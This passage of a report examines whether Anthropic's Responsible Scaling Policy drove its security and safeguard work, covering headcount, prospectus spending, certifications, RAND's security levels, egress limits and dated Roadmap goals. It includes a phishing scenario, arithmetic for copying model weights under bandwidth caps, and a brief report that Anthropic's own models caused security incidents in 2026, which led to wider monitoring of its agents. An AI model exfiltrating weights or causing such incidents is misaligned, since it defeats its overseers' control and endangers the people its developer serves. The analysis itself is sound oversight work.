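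Breaches also lead to security hiring, an effect economists have measured at ordinary firms. In *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, Sarah Bana, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues matched breach records to job postings and compared affected firms with others over time. After a breach, a firm became about two percentage points more likely to advertise a cybersecurity job. Firms also advertised for public relations staff, often before advertising for security staff.

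Two points is a modest effect, and most of these firms had nothing as valuable to steal as the weights of a leading AI model. Still, the study suggests that the timing and type of job postings can help distinguish causes. A surge in security postings just after a breach, along with some for public relations, would look like a reaction to the breach, while a surge in the months before a model launch, without a recent breach, would fit the framework better. Postings miss part of any reaction because companies can also reassign existing employees, as happened with engineers after the 2026 incidents.

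### Eight per cent of a growing company

Anthropic's only published figure for security staff is from May 2024, when it said around 8% of its employees were working on "security-adjacent areas". It didn't define that phrase, which could include many people outside the security team, and it didn't say how many employees it had.

Anthropic's headcount became public later, in the prospectus for its share sale. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, after growing about 170% in the 12 months to that date. That growth rate implies about 1,960 employees in September 2025. The last column below shows how many people would have been doing security-adjacent work if the share had stayed at 8%.

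| Date | Employees | 8% of employees |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | about 940 | 75 |
| 30 September 2025 | about 1,960 | 157 |
| 30 September 2026 | 5,300 | 424 |

Security staff could therefore have increased more than fivefold without any change in priorities. By these figures, the whole workforce grew 8% to 9% a month both before and after September 2025, doubling about every eight and a half months. A security team that doubled in that time would only have kept pace with the company as a whole, even though announcing it would make Anthropic sound as if it were taking security more seriously.

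A change in priorities would show in the share of the workforce doing this work. If 600 people at Anthropic were doing it in September 2026, they would make up 11% of the workforce. Company growth would account for about 350 of the increase since 2024, and a higher priority for security would account for the other 175. If there were 200, the number would still have more than doubled, but the share would have dropped to below 4%. Nothing public rules out either possibility. In 2024 Anthropic expected the share to rise, but it doesn't seem to have said since whether it has. OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't appear to have published comparable figures. A figure for DeepMind would be hard to interpret anyway, because Google's central security teams presumably protect DeepMind's systems too.

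A steady share wouldn't prove that the RSP had no effect. Without it, security might have fallen to 4% as Anthropic hired salespeople, so holding it at 8% would have been an achievement. The share also doesn't show whether the staff were protecting weights or doing the routine security work that Karnofsky fears was neglected.

Even an accurate headcount is becoming a poorer measure of effort. Mint reports that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. The average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If anything like this applies to security engineers, a team of the same size might now build far more than it could two years ago, though it might also have far more code to defend.

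### Security spending in the prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus is by far the most detailed public account of the company's finances. It is the main part of the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, before they first sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed the statement publicly on 26 October 2026 and has amended it since.

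Anthropic's accounts don't list security or safeguards separately. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware), the company has three main costs: running Claude for paying customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Spending on security and safeguards is probably spread over several lines. When a filter checks a customer's request, the computing is part of the cost of serving that customer. Research on better filters would normally count as research and development, and pay for the people who guard the model weights could fall there or under general overheads.

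A rough estimate suggests that these costs would be hard to spot in published totals. If all 424 people in the table above earned $410,000 a year, the top of the salary range for the security risk job, their pay would come to about $174 million. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* puts Anthropic's operating expenses for the first nine months of 2026 at $34.5 billion, including $18.8 billion for computing and infrastructure. At that rate, the security salaries would be about 0.4% of annual expenses. Share awards could multiply the figure, and equipment and outside contractors would add to it, but Anthropic could still double its security staff without changing the totals much.

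Spending on safeguards would be hard to spot for the same reason. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026. Filters that added, say, 5% to the computing involved would have cost about $120 million. Someone who saw the total rise by that much would probably attribute the increase to customer growth.

An amendment filed on 2 November gives an idea of how large a cost must be before Anthropic explains it. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing rented at short notice and $2 billion of charges for its donation-matching programme.

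By this stage, Anthropic's security work was probably limited less by money than by hiring and by how much disruption the company would accept. Mowshowitz points out that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. That was enough to pay for almost any security project. In May 2024 Anthropic had warned that ASL-3 security would mean changing "every aspect of employees' day-to-day workflows". If the RSP led managers to accept those changes, its most important effect would not appear as spending.

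### What legal liability adds

When the prospectus does give a figure, it is more trustworthy than a company blog because American law lets investors sue over material errors, roughly those important enough to matter to a reasonable investor. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the registration statement contained a material false statement when it took effect, or left out a material fact and was misleading as a result. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks handling the sale may also be liable unless they can show that they checked the facts with reasonable care, so they too have reason to question doubtful claims.

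The damages can't exceed the price at which the company offered the shares to the public, but the offering could raise up to $64.35 billion under an amendment of 10 November, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*.

Anthropic warns on the cover of the prospectus that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document, and that the preliminary version is incomplete and may change. The third-quarter accounts are unaudited.

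Liability is most useful for statements that somebody could prove wrong, such as the number of employees, and much less useful for statements about effort. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors it tries to reduce catastrophic risks but that "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful", which would be very hard to prove false. Anthropic declined to comment for the newspaper columnist's article, citing the rules on what it may say before a share sale. The threat of lawsuits therefore makes the document for investors more accurate, but it also encourages vagueness about the things an outsider would want to know.

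Anthropic can also legally say nothing about its security spending, as long as the omission doesn't mislead investors about something material, so its silence is poor evidence that it spends little.

Changes between versions of a prospectus can be informative. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* explains that SEC staff may ask a company to back up its claims or say more about a risk, and that the company often responds by rewriting the passage. Anthropic first submitted its document confidentially on 1 June 2026, amended it five times before publication, and left a table of its contractual obligations blank until November. A company may also revise a prospectus because it has news to report or prefers a different wording.

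Rijo reports that one of the changes on 2 November was a new warning that Anthropic might soon meet the RSP's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which would trigger extra safety rules. Anthropic would have had little reason to list this among the risk factors if the RSP had no effect on its business, so the warning is some evidence that it expected the policy to matter in late 2026. But prospectuses list many remote risks. The warning is also about future models, so it has no bearing on why Anthropic spent money in 2024.

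The SEC normally publishes its letters to a company, and the company's replies, some weeks after it finishes a review. If SEC staff asked Anthropic to substantiate its safety claims, the reply could contain details that have never appeared in the company's blog posts.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

How an AI developer allocates its computing power may reveal more about its investment in safeguards than how it spends its money. Anthropic told investors that customers have consistently wanted more computing power than it has, so whatever it uses for filters or safety research can't be used to earn revenue. The company manages its computing power as a single pool and doesn't disclose how it decides what goes to training, research and customers.

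In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem over the next four years. The commitment was for research rather than security or safeguards, and OpenAI made it several months before adopting a safety framework. But it is the best-known case of an AI company publicly committing a fixed share of a scarce resource to safety.

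*Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* notes that OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, the same month both its leaders left. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team's computing budget had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. According to the same report, nobody had clearly explained to the team how to calculate the 20%.

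OpenAI gave a different account that summer, after a group of US senators asked whether it would honour the pledge. It said the pledge had always covered safety work across the whole company, rather than one team's work. That is hard to reconcile with how the team's members seem to have understood the pledge, though the original wording leaves some room for OpenAI's reading. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published figures that would show whether it kept the pledge on either reading.

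The wording also tied the promise to the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023. If that was 100 units and the company had 1,000 units three years later, the full 20 units would be 2% of the new total. OpenAI could also have put off using most of the compute until the fourth year and still kept the promise. Once the promise covered all safety work, keeping it depended largely on what counted as safety work. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests counts, for example, but it is also part of making a product that businesses will buy.

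The episode fits poorly with Karnofsky's view that a public goal works because everybody in the company knows about it. OpenAI's staff all knew about the 20% pledge, and two senior people had strong reasons to insist on it, yet if Fortune's sources are right, managers kept refusing. They may have refused because nothing else depended on the pledge. An Anthropic team that lacked staff for the ASL-3 filters could argue that, under the RSP, a launch would be delayed without the filters, whereas OpenAI's Superalignment team could be short of chips for months without delaying a product.

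It may also matter that outsiders can attack a filter and publish the results, but had no way to measure OpenAI's computing budget. Although the company had named a number, a team and a deadline, the public learned that the chips hadn't arrived only ten months later, because people were willing to talk to a reporter.

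## Security certifications and audits

A company gets a security certification only after an outside auditor has examined how it works. This makes certifications more reliable evidence than OpenAI's promise of chips to its safety team, which nobody outside the company could check. Anthropic and OpenAI each hold several certifications. But business customers expect the same ones from companies that sell payroll software, and auditors mostly check things that have little to do with stopping a determined thief from copying a model.

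### How a company gets a SOC 2 report

The American accountants' institute, the AICPA, introduced SOC 2 in 2011 for cloud and technology companies, according to arc42's *SOC 2*. SOC 2 is a report containing an accountant's opinion, although people call it a certificate.

The company first chooses which products the auditor will examine and which of five sets of criteria to apply: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", meaning that a system handles data completely and accurately. Managers then describe the system and its controls. According to KPMG's guide to these reports, the controls depend on the company's "service commitments", or what it has promised its customers. The auditor judges whether the description is fair and whether the controls would meet the criteria if they worked as described.

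A SOC 2 Type I report assesses whether a company's security controls are suitably designed on a single date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over at least three months, and usually six to twelve. SOC2Auditors, an unsigned buyers' guide, describes Type I as a popular first step for startups that need to "unblock deals quickly".

Auditors interview staff and check samples of evidence. Suppose a company gave 500 people access to a sensitive system during the year, and the auditor checks whether a manager approved access for 25 of them, chosen at random. If 50 of the 500 had no approval, the sample would include at least one of them about 93% of the time. If only one person had no approval, the auditor would miss that person 95% of the time. Sampling is a good way to find out whether a company generally follows its own rules, but it can miss a single unapproved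 account, which is enough for a thief to get in.

The auditor's opinion in a SOC 2 report offers "reasonable assurance", in the wording of a model report from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The report also lists the auditor's tests and any failures found. Two companies can both have a SOC 2 report even if one did much better than the other, and the public normally can't tell which did better because companies show the reports only to customers. A company can also publish a SOC 3 report, which contains the auditor's opinion and only a short description of the system, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

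Even customers don't always read SOC 2 reports closely. In Linford & Co's *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, an auditor recalls going through a supplier's report with a client and finding that it had no auditor's opinion and that the supplier had written all of it.

### The ISO standards and FedRAMP

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company seeking certification decides which parts of its business to include, assesses the risks to them and chooses controls. In a "statement of applicability", it goes through the standard's list of controls and explains why it has left any out. An accredited certification body reads the documents, then checks whether staff follow them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter audits in between.

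ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same method to AI. Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate in January 2025 and listed what its management system covered, including rules for secure and ethical development, testing and monitoring, and clear responsibility for oversight. An auditor can confirm that a company has and follows a procedure for assessing a new model's risks. But the standard doesn't set a level of danger at which a model needs extra protection, as a safety framework does, or specify how hard the model's weights should be to steal.

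FedRAMP gives companies less choice over their security controls, because the US government sets them at a Low, Moderate or High level depending on how much damage a breach could do. An independent assessor tests the service, officials decide whether to authorise it, and the company must keep supplying evidence about its security afterwards.

| Credential | What a pass shows | What the public usually can't read |
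|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | The chosen controls were suitable on one date | The description of the controls |
| SOC 2 Type II | The controls generally worked for several months | The tests and the failures |
| ISO 27001 | The company manages security risks methodically in the areas it chose | The risk assessment and the audit report |
| ISO 42001 | The company manages AI risks methodically | The risk assessment and the audit report |
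| FedRAMP | A particular service met the government's list at the stated level | The security plan and the test results |

### What Anthropic and OpenAI hold

Anthropic lists SOC 2 Type I and Type II, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 for its commercial products, without dates, and offers copies on request. According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, the company's two latest SOC 2 reports cover January to June 2025 and July 2025 to June 2026, with no gap between them. Both cover every SOC 2 category except processing integrity. OpenAI's ISO 27001 certificate is public, but only customers with an account can read the SOC 2 reports.

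OpenAI's *Security & privacy* also lists ISO 42001 and PCI DSS. PCI DSS is a standard for handling card payments, and it applies only to the parts of ChatGPT that process them. OpenAI says the Cloud Security Alliance's registry has evaluated its business products, but the badge beside this claim is labeled "Self-Assessment".

OpenAI's certificates seem to be meant for organisations that buy its products. *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight products for businesses, schools and hospitals, and two for government, which have FedRAMP authorisation at the Low and Moderate levels. OpenAI's Trust Portal also names customers such as Morgan Stanley and Moderna, and invites visitors to start a "security review", the check a large company makes before it buys software. The product list has no entry for the computers on which OpenAI trains its models. The model weights have to be on the servers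 that run the listed products, so auditors may well examine some of the controls that protect the weights, but an outsider can't tell how closely.

Google is a poor comparison, because its cloud business was collecting certificates like these long before any AI developer had a safety framework.

### Dates that fit two explanations

OpenAI began selling ChatGPT Enterprise in August 2023 and adopted its safety framework in December. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and launched Claude Enterprise a year later. CIO Dive reported at the time that Anthropic had worked on a security strategy that could win over cautious business customers. Anthropic received its ISO 42001 certificate in January 2025, about four months after launching Claude Enterprise and four months before activating ASL-3. It may have wanted the certificate for customers, for its safety work,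 or for both.

Anthropic said in its announcement that the certificate built on existing work, including the RSP. This is plausible, since a company with a written policy for assessing its models already has some of the documents an ISO 42001 auditor will ask for. But in that case the RSP made a certificate easier to get, a much smaller effect than Anthropic claims for the policy.

OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report came out after June 2026 but describes controls from July 2025 onwards, and some of those had probably existed for years. The start of the period a report covers therefore shows that a control was in place by then, but not when the company introduced it.

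The certificates developers obtain to sell to governments add little further evidence. Plushcap, a site that indexes company blogs, lists an Anthropic post from 2 April 2025 announcing FedRAMP High authorisation for Claude on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. Google presumably provides much of the security involved. Claude is also certified for use by Texas state agencies. TX-RAMP's *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) describes Claude as running in an environment that Anthropic's SOC 2 Type II audit covered, so the certificate and the audit report cover some of the same controls.

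OpenAI described its risk management in a submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an international scheme for voluntary reports by AI developers. It said that its general principles followed ISO 27001 and guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, and that the considerations specific to AI came from its safety framework. If the work is organised this way, an ISO 27001 certificate is mostly evidence about the general risk management that OpenAI would need anyway.

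### RAND's five security levels

In a 2024 report, the American research organisation RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 employees of frontier AI companies, about which kinds of attacker could manage each method. They then placed most defences at the lowest security level where attackers could realistically use the method the defence guards against.

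| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Some of the measures | Example of an existing standard included |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic encryption, access logs | The lowest level of the Zero Trust Maturity Model, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, hardware keys for logging in | NIST's rules for secure software development |
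| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that makes weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security | NIST SP 800-171, for contractors with sensitive government data |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers | FedRAMP High |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers | Protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence |

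FedRAMP High is only one of many items on the SL4 list, which also includes everything from the levels below. The Vertex AI authorisation therefore doesn't show that Claude's weights have SL4 protection. The weights also exist in the places where Anthropic trains and studies its models. RAND warns that strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere, so an extra copy on a badly protected server would leave the weights exposed.

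RAND also says that its levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on the higher levels ranged from thinking that SL3 measures would stop everybody to thinking that nothing would seriously hinder the strongest states. They disagreed in particular about limits on outgoing data, which some thought were extremely useful and cost little, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

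Limits on outgoing data to prevent the theft of model weights are among Anthropic's best-known ASL-3 measures. None of the certificates Anthropic lists requires limits for this purpose, so audits don't explain why it adopted them.

However, the levels aren't a completely independent standard. RAND designed them to fit the safety frameworks that companies had already published, and it thanks Karnofsky for helping with the report's editing, reviewing and strategic thinking. If Anthropic's security resembles RAND's recommendations, that could be partly because some of the same people influenced both.

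The levels also apply only to weights that a company wants to keep secret. Protecting copies of a model is pointless once anyone can download it, as RAND notes, so a certificate would mean little for the models whose weights Meta has released. The levels also don't cover research ideas, which are worth stealing too and which a person can sometimes pass on in a brief conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* sets out a separate scale for them.

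Lisa Thiergart co-leads a group of about 40 people working to make RAND's SL5 possible. In a talk in May 2025, the month Anthropic activated ASL-3, she estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that others were well behind (Thiergart, 2025, *Security*). Her estimate was informal, since companies don't publish their levels. She also said that some weights were still on researchers' own computers and laptops, which SL2 doesn't allow. At the time, OpenAI was partway through a SOC 2 audit period, and Anthropic already had its ISO 42001 certificate. An outsider could not have used either credential to determine the company's level on RAND's scale.

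### A control that passes the audit

Many companies require staff to log in with a second proof of identity as well as a password. If a company includes this rule in its SOC 2 description, the auditor might check a sample of accounts, find that each requires a code from the employee's phone, and report that the control works.

A criminal group that wants a developer's model weights emails an engineer a link to a copy of the company's login page. The engineer enters the password and the login code. The fake page passes both to the real site within seconds, which lets the attackers log in as the engineer.

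RAND's benchmark relies on phone codes only at SL1. From SL2 onwards, it calls for hardware keys for access to the weights. These small devices tie each login to the real site's address, so a fake page can't capture anything usable. Anthropic originally promised that ASL-3 security would probably defeat any non-state attacker, including this group. Anthropic and OpenAI may well use hardware keys everywhere that matters, but a company could get a clean SOC 2 report without them.

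Hardware keys don't stop an engineer from stealing the weights, because the engineer has a valid key. RAND addresses insider threats starting at SL3, where it recommends that more than one person authorise sensitive access. Anthropic's ASL-3 rules meet this recommendation by requiring a second person to approve access to the weights. SOC 2 doesn't require such a rule, so the rule is better evidence than a SOC 2 report that the RSP had some influence, although a company worried about disloyal staff would want the rule anyway.

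### What the paperwork is good for

A company can get certified while choosing a narrow scope or committing itself to very little, and the supplier that wrote its own SOC 2 report obviously wanted the label more than the security. But breaches at certified companies wouldn't prove that certificates are mostly for show. Certified companies tend to be larger and hold more valuable data, so they attract more attackers, and they may also be better at noticing a breach. A fair test would compare breaches at the same companies before and after certification, alongside similar companies that were certified later.

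Annual audits are also useful because, to pass them, a company has to know what systems it has, decide who is responsible for them, keep records of who has access, and remove access when people leave. These practices wouldn't stop a foreign intelligence service, but RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that getting the basics right matters, because a security team can't protect or monitor systems it doesn't control. RAND generally advises companies to get the measures at one security level working properly before they spend heavily on the next.

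Karnofsky also fears that the RSP may have pushed this work aside at Anthropic. A security team that would rather be protecting the model weights still has to do some routine maintenance before an audit, and customers will notice if the next SOC 2 report is missing. Commercial pressure may therefore have made up for a weakness in the RSP.

The SOC 2 reports might show whether routine security suffered during the push for ASL-3. If the auditor found two failures in the year before the push and nine during it, with similar scope and tests, that would support Karnofsky's worry. Anthropic's business customers may already have both reports.

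### Auditing the framework itself

An auditor could also test whether a developer meets the requirements of its safety framework. The Cloud Security Alliance's model report is for a SOC 2 examination that adds the Alliance's own list of controls to the usual criteria. A developer could add its framework's requirements in much the same way.

In July 2026 Anthropic described its accredited certifications as "independent validation of our risk frameworks", but named only ISO 42001. It also said that independent assessors evaluate its security measures and that it makes the resulting documents available through its Trust Center, but it didn't say that the assessors had tested the ASL-3 security standard. Outsiders also review its Risk Reports, but reviewing a company's risk assessment is different from testing whether someone can gain unauthorized access to the model weights.

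Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how far ASL-3 covered insiders, so an auditor would have to choose an interpretation before testing Anthropic against the standard. If the auditor stated that interpretation in a published opinion, outsiders would know whether Anthropic had met a demanding standard or an easy one.

Anthropic would have good reason not to publish everything, since a list of failed controls would help a thief. A short report like a SOC 3 could name the standard, the systems examined, the kinds of attacker considered and the auditor's conclusion, without giving the details. Anthropic would still be paying the auditor, as clients do in other SOC 2 work, and the auditor would need people who know how to attack AI systems as well as people who can check records.

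The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which covers the highest security level, argues that frontier AI needs security standards that are written for its own data centres, that developers can update, and that don't slow their work more than necessary. An advantage of an outside standard like this would be that a company couldn't rewrite it just before a launch, as Anthropic did with its own framework when it narrowed ASL-3.

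Even a thorough audit would normally show only that a control exists and works. To find out whether the RSP was the reason for it, the auditor would also have to read Anthropic's planning documents from the time. The auditor could read them in confidence and publish only the dates and the conclusion. Ordinary security audits don't include this review, so Anthropic would have to ask for it.

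## Safeguard reports, dated goals and outside review

No auditor appears to have published an opinion on whether Anthropic meets its own ASL-3 standard. Most of what outsiders know comes from the company, which published a list of planned measures in October 2024, a report on what it had built in May 2025, and dated goals and risk assessments in 2026. These documents describe work that the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) called for, so they are more direct evidence on the forcing-function claim than a SOC 2 report is. But Anthropic wrote both the policy and the reports, and it usually decides for itself whether it has done enough.

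### What Anthropic planned and what it reported

The ASL-3 security standard left most of the details to Anthropic. The company had to map the threats to its model weights, follow recognised security frameworks, plan audits, and document how partners who run its models would meet the same requirements. Anthropic's May 2025 report matched its measures to these requirements. Many of the measures came from a "non-binding" list of 17 planned security measures that Anthropic had published seven months earlier.

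| Measure reported in May 2025 | Part of the standard | In the October 2024 plan? |
|---|---|---|
| A second person approves access to weights, for a limited time | Access controls | Yes |
| Staff devices run only approved software | Lifecycle security | Yes |
| Extra review and digital signatures for changes to sensitive code | Lifecycle security | Code review only |
| Decoys that reveal intruders | Monitoring | Yes, including fake model weights |
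| Limits on data leaving the systems that hold the weights | Monitoring | No |
| Layered office security, monitoring and guest management | Physical security | No, the plan listed sweeps for hidden devices and intruders, and tests of physical security |

The safeguards matched the plan even more closely. The 2025 report included all four layers Anthropic had described in 2024: vetting of customers who need exemptions, real-time filters, slower checks of past conversations, and a procedure for patching jailbreaks. Anthropic therefore did much of what it had announced, though this doesn't show that the RSP was the reason. The company had also said in October 2024 that many of the security measures were already in place.

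Anthropic discussed the approval rule for weights in a July 2023 post, two months before it published the RSP. Staff were probably drafting the policy by then, so it could still have influenced the rule, but the timing makes the rule weaker evidence of that than it first appears.

The design of the filters is better evidence. After consulting biosecurity experts, Anthropic concluded that a model would help someone build a weapon mainly through repeated exchanges over a long period. It therefore concentrated on "universal" jailbreaks, which work reliably on one question after another. The filters often block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin, but Anthropic did not design them to do so. A company that mainly wanted to avoid embarrassing headlines would have started by blocking such facts, because reporters would test the model by asking for them.

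The staffing figures count against the claim. The standard anticipated that 5% to 10% of employees would work on security. In Anthropic's two published figures, that share fell from around 8%, when the company expected it to grow, to 5.2% a year later, in May 2025. If the workforce grew steadily between December 2024 and September 2025, Anthropic had about 1,400 employees at the time of the May report, and about 70 of them worked on security. The number of security staff may have risen over the year, and Anthropic may have changed how it counted them. But if the policy was leading Anthropic to shift staff towards security before the ASL-3 launch, the share should have gone up. Since 8% was already within the anticipated range, the target gave managers no reason to raise it.

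Anthropic had planned regular sweeps for hidden devices using specialist equipment, but its 2025 report doesn't mention them. Its summary of the March 2025 policy revision covers changes to thresholds and doesn't indicate that it had dropped the plan. In May it listed surveillance implants among the threats it had considered, but didn't say that anyone was looking for them. Anthropic may have been sweeping its offices without reporting it, since it summarised its more familiar measures only briefly. It may also have decided that the sweeps weren't worth the trouble, which it was free to do because the plan was non-binding.

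Anthropic also acknowledged that it was still reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, but didn't say how many there were. Outside auditors had suggested important improvements to an early design, but Anthropic didn't name the auditors or publish their findings. The standard required only plans for audits, so Anthropic could meet it before anyone independent had tested the finished controls.

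### Limits on outgoing data

Anthropic's egress bandwidth controls cap how fast data can leave the systems where it stores its model weights. Weights are far larger than most other secrets, so the cap makes stealing them much harder than it makes stealing other information.

Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models. Suppose a model consists of a trillion numbers and each takes up two bytes. The file is then two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and the time needed to copy it out is:

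time in seconds = file size in bits ÷ bits per second

| Cap on outgoing data | Full file | File compressed to a quarter of its size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |

If the security team took two days to notice an unusual transfer and cut the connection, a thief capped at 10 megabits per second would have about a tenth of the full file by then. With a cap of 100 megabits per second, the thief would already have all of it. A thief who used only a tenth of the allowance to avoid attention would need ten times as long. A 100-kilobyte document describing a secret training method would get out in less than a tenth of a second even under the lower cap. A cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying data out on a disk.

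In May 2025 Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" and didn't say how tight they were. It expected to lower them over time until stealing the weights undetected became very difficult, which implies that they weren't yet that low. Anthropic said that to set the limits, staff had to find out where data was leaving its systems, and that this helped them detect attacks. It called this a "forcing function", and nine months later it made the same claim for the RSP as a whole.

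The bandwidth limits are better evidence for the RSP's influence than most of the other controls. Anthropic said that many of its measures followed practices at other security-conscious organisations, but it considered the limits more unusual and experimental. It therefore probably didn't adopt them as ordinary good practice, though fear of theft could have been the reason. Neither the ASL-3 standard nor the October 2024 plan mentions bandwidth. Anthropic may have left the limits out to avoid warning attackers, or staff may have thought of them later as a way to meet the standard's general aim.

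Karnofsky, who credits the RSP with this work, doubts that ASL-3 required it. If he is right, the limits exist partly because the standard was ambiguous and some staff interpreted it more strictly. The policy would still have caused the work, but Anthropic might not have chosen to do it if it had been clearer about what it wanted.

### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Since February 2026 Anthropic has relied on published goals to motivate this kind of work. Under the July 2026 version of the RSP, the goals should be "ambitious but achievable", and Anthropic must report whether it meets them. It may change them, but it says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) lists the current goals and logs changes to them, and *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the original wording of old ones. As of late November, the latest grades were from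 19 October.

| Security or safeguard goal | Target date | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Complete, reported 2 April |
| Study how staff would work under extreme security, including isolated networks | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype that checks which weights produced an answer | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
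| Make many smaller security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open, widened in October to cover data centres and platforms |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | Complete on 29 March, with no follow-up goal |
| Find jailbreaks better than bug bounty participants can | 1 January 2027 | Complete on 6 October |
| Investigate attacks automatically, starting with some products | 1 January 2027 | Open |
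| Record and monitor all critical AI development inside the company | 1 January 2027 | Open |

Anthropic also set goals for alignment and policy. It retired the alignment goal in October and acknowledged that it had tested its arguments less extensively than intended. It believes its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for policymakers, fulfilled the policy goal. The document is public, so readers can assess that claim.

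The dated goals are useful because Anthropic wrote them down before it knew the outcomes, whereas Karnofsky wrote his account of the old RSP afterwards. Anthropic also said it was "highly confident" that it would start the research projects and finish the data report on time, so its success with those goals shows little. It would probably have written an internal report by April whether or not the public knew about the deadline.

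The isolated-network study is more informative. In May Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months to free staff for the smaller security improvements. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but it kept the goal. By October it had built prototype environments, begun putting some of the controls into production, and decided to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. Companies tend to quietly drop projects that managers doubt and have already postponed, so the public goal may have kept this one going. But Anthropic had other reasons to continue, including security incidents at AI companies that summer.

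The postponement is also relevant to Karnofsky's fear that the old RSP drew attention away from dull, general improvements. The new Roadmap has a goal for such improvements, and Anthropic prioritized that work over the more ambitious project.

In at least one case, however, Anthropic thought that important safeguard work would get done without a public goal. After finishing the report, it started a major project to change how it keeps data for some future models, but declined to set a public goal for the project because "other internal processes will provide adequate forcing functions".

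### The trouble with grading oneself

Anthropic sets its own goals, decides what counts as meeting them, and grades the results. The isolated-network project was supposed to include matching physical security. Anthropic says it mostly left this out in favour of other work, but it still graded the goal as broadly achieved, when an outside reviewer might have judged it half done.

In February, Anthropic set a clearer test for the jailbreak goal, requiring its internal findings to be more substantial overall than those of the bug bounty participants. In October, it reported that its automated system had clearly outperformed the participants. The original goal covered filters for chemical and biological weapons, but the published comparison covers only biological weapons. Anthropic has promised a fuller account, which would let other researchers judge whether the comparison was fair.

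The goal due in July 2027 will be the hardest for outsiders to check. Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of the security improvements on a list that the public can't see. If Anthropic added ten easy items and dropped three hard ones, an outsider wouldn't know. Employees would, because all full-time staff can read the unredacted Roadmap. That fits Karnofsky's view that these goals work mainly because colleagues would notice a failure.

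A reasonable change to a requirement can still make a company's compliance record harder to interpret. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of model tests three days after the RSP's deadline. It had just extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. The delay was short, and the longer interval may well have produced better tests. But if a company often relaxes a rule after missing it, its later compliance record will make its performance look better than it is.

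Two of the Roadmap's goals, including one on monitoring, are due on 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that in August 2026, after its own models caused security incidents, the company expanded its monitoring to cover most internal use of its most advanced AI agents. If Anthropic meets the monitoring goal on time, outsiders should be careful about crediting the Roadmap, because the incidents may have contributed more.

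### Risk Reports

The RSP also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The first one, from February 2026, assesses how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe, given their abilities and the protections in place. If Anthropic describes a protection in a Risk Report, it must either maintain that protection or track and report noteworthy changes to it. This makes it awkward to weaken a protection quietly, an effect Karnofsky noticed after the ASL-3 report.

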